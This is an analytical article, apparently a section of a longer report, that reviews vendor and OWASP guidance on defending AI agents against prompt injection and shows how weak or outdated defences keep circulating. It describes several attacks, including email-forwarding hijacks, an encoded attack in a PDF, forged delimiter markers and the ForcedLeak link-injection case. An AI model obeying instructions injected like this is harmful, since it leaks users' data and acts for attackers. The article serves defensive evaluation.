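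Salesforce also runs AgentExchange, a marketplace where other companies list products for Agentforce, its platform for AI agents. Salesforce's *Secure Your Agentforce Prompts* requires developers to "employ a prompt-injection mitigation strategy" if a prompt in one of these products contains untrusted input. Its *Security Requirements for ISV Partners and AgentExchange Solutions* (2023) requires companies to confirm that they have complied whenever they create or edit a listing.

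The rule on prompts doesn't set an attack success rate, a number of tries or any other measure of strength. A company that added one reminder sentence could truthfully say it had a strategy. Some products must also pass a Salesforce security review, which might catch such a weak defence, but Salesforce "makes no guarantees" about the security of partners' products and leaves customers to judge it for themselves.

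The date on the requirements doesn't help much in judging how current they are, either. According to their heading, they took effect in August 2023, but they cover Agentforce, which Salesforce launched in 2024.

Salesforce's *Prompt Injection Mitigation Resources* is a reading list that includes Schulhoff's page, OWASP's entry on prompt injection and several other guides, but none of the studies in which attackers adapted to the defences. Salesforce does tell its partners that this is an evolving area and that they should watch for new strategies.

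Other writers were still adopting the sandwich defence in 2026. Wildpines' *The Sandwich Defense*, a blog post from 31 January, recommends it for agents that read email. The post opens with a case in which researchers got an agent called Moltbot to forward five messages to an attacker within five minutes. Three months before the post, Nasr and colleagues had found the defence very weak on this kind of task. Howdy's company blog lists the sandwich defence among "state-of-the-art approaches".

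### What AWS based its guide on

In March 2024, AWS published *Prompt engineering best practices to avoid prompt injection attacks on modern LLMs* (Cui, Ivanovic and Stuart, 2024), which promises a small number of "brief but effective guardrails" that improve security against common attacks. AWS tested each guardrail against its own list of attack types, which it describes as incomplete but sufficient to cover most attacks on an application that retrieves documents. This was a static test, and AWS doesn't claim it was anything more.

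The reading list in AWS's guide has five entries: two GitHub collections of links and teaching material, two prompting guides and a blog post. One of the prompting guides is Schulhoff's Learn Prompting, and OWASP maintains one of the GitHub collections. Salesforce also refers its developers to Learn Prompting and OWASP. A developer who finds similar advice from AWS and Salesforce might take it as independent confirmation, even though both companies recommend some of the same sources.

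Researchers and developers had published warnings before AWS released its guide in March 2024. In September 2022, Willison wrote that proposed extra layers of protection sounded promising but were often easy to subvert. He was particularly critical of using one language model to detect attacks on another. Willison (2024) quoted a NIST report's statement in January that there was "no comprehensive or foolproof solution" to adversarial prompts. One of the measures in the AWS guide is to instruct the application's own model to recognise attacks.

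This doesn't make the guide dishonest. Cui and colleagues write about reducing risk, and a developer who reads closely will notice the phrase "common attack patterns". But the word "effective" is easier to remember than its conditions, and the guide gives no success rate to compare with newer results.

### When advice becomes a checklist

OWASP's lists are written as advice, but other organisations use them as requirements. *LLM risk mitigation (OWASP top 10)*, a page in an online catalogue of security controls, quotes an example from Australia's Information Security Manual. The control, ISM-1923, requires developers of language-model applications to mitigate the risks in OWASP's Top 10 for those applications. As quoted, it doesn't mention any particular defence.

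Under a separate "OWASP" heading, the catalogue then recommends that developers use parameterised queries and escaping to protect the model's input. It cites the injection entry in OWASP's 2021 list, which covers web applications. Somebody seems to have matched two lists by the word "injection" and copied the remedy. This defence doesn't exist for language models, but a company following the catalogue could believe that the Australian government had recommended it.

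Parameterised queries are still useful in these applications, but for what the model sends to other software. IBM explains that developers can separate commands from data there, but can't easily do so in what the model reads. If the mail assistant searches a customer database, for example, its code should treat the search term purely as a value.

Checklists can also run automatically. skills.sh's *Prompt Injection Security Review* is a set of instructions for an AI coding assistant to review a company's code. It has 51 checks, 23 of them based on OWASP's 2025 entry and its cheat sheet. The table shows how seriously the assistant should treat five of the checks.

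| What the code lacks | Severity |
|---|---|
| Set labels around instructions and data, followed by a reminder | Critical |
| Human approval for destructive actions | Critical |
| A system prompt with all five required elements, such as a role and a rule against following instructions in user input | High |
| Least privilege | High |
| Adversarial testing | Medium, and not a failure |

Missing labels therefore count as more serious than excessive permissions. A team can clear a critical finding in a few minutes by adding the labels to its prompts, while reducing an agent's access may take weeks and clears only a high-severity one. The team can avoid a failure without attacking its own application.

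The labels are also the same for everyone, and the checklist is public, so an attacker can easily forge them. Code that follows Salesforce's advice and uses a new random marker for every call would fail this check as written until the developer added the standard labels as well.

The checklist credits this pattern partly to StruQ, but typing similar labels into an ordinary model's prompt doesn't reproduce StruQ's training.

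Elsewhere, the checklist is stricter than OWASP's sample code. For example, it doesn't accept search patterns alone as a way to detect attacks, and it requires developers to check a model's output before running it as code. A company could sensibly use it as a list of things to look for, but it would be misleading to report the number of passed checks as a measure of resistance to attack.

A passing audit can be misleading even when the auditor has done nothing wrong. On 30 April 2026, Gen Agent Trust Hub's *developing-agentforce* (2026) gave a passing grade and a "safe" rating to a set of instructions for building Agentforce agents. The audit notes that the templates tell agents to ignore users who try to override the rules, and that the instructions describe this as a hardening technique. The audit assessed whether the instructions are safe to install, and it reports no attempt to attack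 the resulting agents.

AWS has a checklist of its own, the generative AI lens, which customers use to review their designs. AWS's *GENSEC04-BP02 Sanitize and validate user inputs to foundation models* rates the risk of skipping this practice as high. It resembles OWASP's advice on filtering but doesn't cite OWASP, so the two may have developed separately. The testing procedure has three steps:

1. Set up a guardrail with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails or a similar product.
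2. Test it against a curated list of prompts that simulate injections.
3. Keep refining it until it stops them.

Any patient team will eventually pass, because step 3 continues until the guardrail stops every attack on the list. The team could pass by adding the test phrases to a blocklist, which AWS suggests as one way to check prompts, but this would provide very little evidence that the guardrail could stop a reworded attack. AWS also recommends limiting how many requests a user can make, which would slow down an attacker who keeps trying.

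### How one result travelled

Researchers still cite Microsoft's 2024 figure for spotlighting, a drop in attack success from over 50 per cent to below 2 per cent. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, October 2026), a study of AI tools that help investigators examine seized phones and computers, repeats the figure in its review of existing defences. It also repeats the inventors' warning that an attacker who knows a fixed marking scheme can forge the marks.

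The figure is a poor guide to the situation Breitinger and colleagues study. It comes from simple fixed attacks on models from 2023, whereas a suspect has a strong incentive to prepare carefully. They point out that a commercial forensic product uses the same prompts for all its customers, so a suspect could study a copy in advance. They don't present spotlighting as a solution, and they note that it can't help when the evidence contains a false claim instead of an instruction. Someone who copies only the figure from their paper will leave out these caveats.

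Reviews of the research can keep old results in use. *A Systematic Literature Review on LLM Defenses Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreaking* (Barcha Correia, Achjian and colleagues, January 2026) catalogues 88 studies to help developers find defences for their own systems. It lists the results that each defence's inventors reported.

The review by Barcha Correia and colleagues lists spotlighting as cutting the attack success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo from 26.3 to 1 per cent, but does not identify the attacks used. The reviewers generally averaged results across tasks. With encoding, the attack success rate was zero on summaries and 1.8 per cent on questions, which averages to about 1 per cent. If the review's figure is that average, it describes the one form of spotlighting that Microsoft's researchers advised against using on that model.

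The results listed in such a catalogue can differ greatly from those of later tests. For Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaking, the review gives an attack success rate of 2 per cent, down from 39. Nasr and colleagues later reached 100 per cent with a trained attacker, using requests from the same benchmark, HarmBench.

Timing explains part of the gap, since the review covers studies available by August 2025, two months before Nasr and colleagues released theirs. But the catalogue also includes at least one defence whose paper dates from October 2025. The selection rules probably matter more. Barcha Correia and colleagues looked for studies that propose, build and test a defence, and rejected 154 of the 250 they found for not doing so. They included a few attack tools as ways to evaluate a system. Otherwise, a paper that only breaks other people's defences doesn't qualify, so even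 a later edition with the same rules could miss evidence that a defence had failed.

The researchers acknowledge some of these problems, warning that results from different papers aren't really comparable and asking for false positive rates. But they also write that safety training, careful prompts and filters together tend to be "highly effective", without giving a figure for the combination. A developer looking for a recommendation is likely to remember that phrase.

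Newsletters can misreport research. Daily Dose of DS's *5 Practical Defenses for Prompt Injection in LLMs* credits spotlighting to Google, although it came from Microsoft, and reports that even simple delimiters reduced injection significantly. Delimiters did help in one of Microsoft's tests, but Microsoft's researchers recommended against them.

### Advice borrowed from jailbreaking

Some weak advice comes from research on jailbreaking, which is a different problem. The review by Barcha Correia and colleagues follows NIST in treating jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection, so it lists defences against both together. Its main evidence for sandwiching comes from Self-Reminder, a 2023 method that adds ethical reminders before and after a user's message. The method cut the jailbreak success rate from 20 to 4.7 per cent on one version of ChatGPT.

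Those tests measured whether users could make a chatbot produce harmful content. A reminder to behave responsibly is unlikely to make the mail assistant refuse a polite request to forward an invoice. IBM nevertheless says such reminders can weaken injection attempts. AWS's lens includes a similar example, which tells the model to stay ethical and follow its safety rules whatever the user writes.

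W3Schools, a popular site for learning to program, has a lesson called *AWS Addressing Prompt Misuses* that tells students to avoid prompt injection by adding guardrails to the prompt. It demonstrates a rule that makes the model refuse any request containing the word "hack", which has the same weaknesses as other keyword rules. In the example, the user asks for harmful information, which is a jailbreak rather than prompt injection. The lesson doesn't cite AWS's March 2024 guide, so it may not be based on it.

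### Sellers and summarisers

Many companies that write about prompt injection also sell defences against it. IBM's guide ends by promoting its watsonx products. IBM's *How AI can be hacked with prompt injection* summarises NIST's recommendations and ends by promoting IBM's security services. Lakera, which sells a detector, includes an endorsement from its customer Dropbox in a guide to writing prompts. AWS names its own guardrail product in the first step of its testing procedure.

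A commercial interest doesn't make the advice wrong. IBM, for example, tells readers that none of its measures is foolproof and that one well-written prompt can fool both a classifier and the application behind it. Commercial interest is more likely to affect which advice gets attention, because a vendor can sell a detector but earns nothing when a company decides that its mail assistant doesn't need to send mail.

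People who break defences also have financial interests. Schulhoff runs HackAPrompt, which organises attack contests, and Learn Prompting sells a course in attacking AI systems. He would gain from telling readers that the sandwich defence fails, but his page omits this. Neglect explains the omission better than financial interest does. Updating an old lesson brings little reward, and a site with hundreds of lessons may have nobody assigned to update them.

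Automatic summaries can remove the remaining hedges from a text. Salesforce writes that developers "may need to use a combination" of techniques. *Agentforce Integration Security / General Integration Security Practices*, an FAQ that appears to be machine-written, turns this into an instruction to use multiple techniques. This small change makes the number of defences sound like the goal. A developer could follow that instruction by using a marker, a reminder and a role statement, all of which depend on the same model. The FAQ keeps some better advice, such as treating all model output as untrusted.

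### What companies have built

Companies describe using these methods in their own products. Salesforce's Einstein Trust Layer sits between the company's applications and the models. According to Salesforce's *Mitigating LLM Risks*, it adds a warning to each prompt, puts the user's data in a separate prompt, and places instructions after the user's text, which is called "post-prompting". In a blog post on context engineering, Salesforce calls tags around untrusted data its core defence against prompt injection and writes that the model is "forced to respect" them, although a model can ignore them.

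The same post describes a much stronger control. When an agent searches for similar support cases, the search software returns only records the current user has permission to read. An attacker's message can't change those permissions, although it could still cause the agent to misuse anything that user is allowed to see. Salesforce evidently uses both containment and prompting, so judging its products by its page on sandwiching would be unfair.

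*Why Every Defense Against Prompt Injection Gets Broken* (Elumalai, 2026) describes a team that relied on filtering. A senior engineer spent two weeks protecting an assistant that handled insurance claims. The defences included input sanitisation, a blocklist of more than 400 attack patterns, a classifier and a limit on requests. On the first day of a security test, the testers got through in 11 minutes with an encoded attack inside a PDF attachment.

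This is one anecdote, and Elumalai doesn't name the company. Together with Salesforce's descriptions and Dropbox's endorsement of Lakera, it shows that organisations have adopted the methods in the guides. These examples can't show what share of organisations use those methods, or how many rely on them alone. Measuring that would take a survey of deployed systems, preferably with access to the code, because a team that reports "input validation" in a questionnaire might mean four search patterns or a strict check on every recipient's address.

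### How long corrections take

Publishers responded at very different speeds after Nasr and colleagues released their study in October 2025.

| Publication | Date it carries | Position after the study |
|---|---|---|
| NCSC article by David C | December 2025 | New advice based on containment, two months later |
| OWASP's Top 10 | November 2024 | New edition in August 2026, ten months later |
| Salesforce's page on sandwiching | None | Still recommended the method ten months later |
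| IBM's guide | None | Still compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 eleven months later |
| Schulhoff's page on sandwiching | October 2024 | Unchanged thirteen months later |

The NCSC and OWASP may have changed their advice for other reasons, so the table doesn't measure the study's influence. October 2025 is also a late starting point, because Toyer and colleagues had already concluded from their online game in 2024 that prompting was not a sufficient safeguard.

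Old editions of guidance stay in use after new ones come out. CrowdStrike's page still follows an OWASP list from October 2023, which is two editions out of date. The skills.sh checklist uses the 2025 edition, so a coding assistant that follows it will keep applying the older advice until somebody rewrites the file. Even OWASP's landing page still listed the 2025 edition as the newest more than a week after its successor came out.

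Trade publications have started to spread the newer findings. Elumalai's article appeared on DZone, a site for software developers, in April 2026, six months after the study. Elumalai advises developers to start by removing tools that the model doesn't need, then to check the details of every tool call with ordinary code. Filters and classifiers come last, to reduce the number of attacks that reach the stronger defences. This would reverse the order of work for someone who had just read OWASP's 2025 list.

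Elumalai's retelling also loses some details. The headline says that every defence gets broken, but Nasr and colleagues tested 12 and left out designs that fix an agent's plan before the agent reads untrusted text. Elumalai also recommends having a separate model read outside documents and pass structured facts and summaries to the main model. If those summaries contain free text, they could carry an attacker's instruction to the main model. CaMeL's design prevents this.

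Salesforce has also strengthened its products without updating its page on sandwiching. PromptArmor describes an attack in which someone hides instructions in a sales enquiry, and an agent that later reads it puts a link to the attacker's site in its answer. When Salesforce's web application displays an answer, it now removes any link the customer hasn't marked as trusted. TechNadu covered the change in *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*, soon after reporting on ForcedLeak, a vulnerability that had exposed customer records through indirect injection.

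This control works however the attacker words the enquiry, if the list of trusted addresses is short. Administrators can approve many addresses with a wildcard, and each approval applies to the customer's whole Salesforce system, so a careless entry could reopen the route. A developer who consults Salesforce's page on sandwiching for help with prompt injection won't find this control mentioned there.
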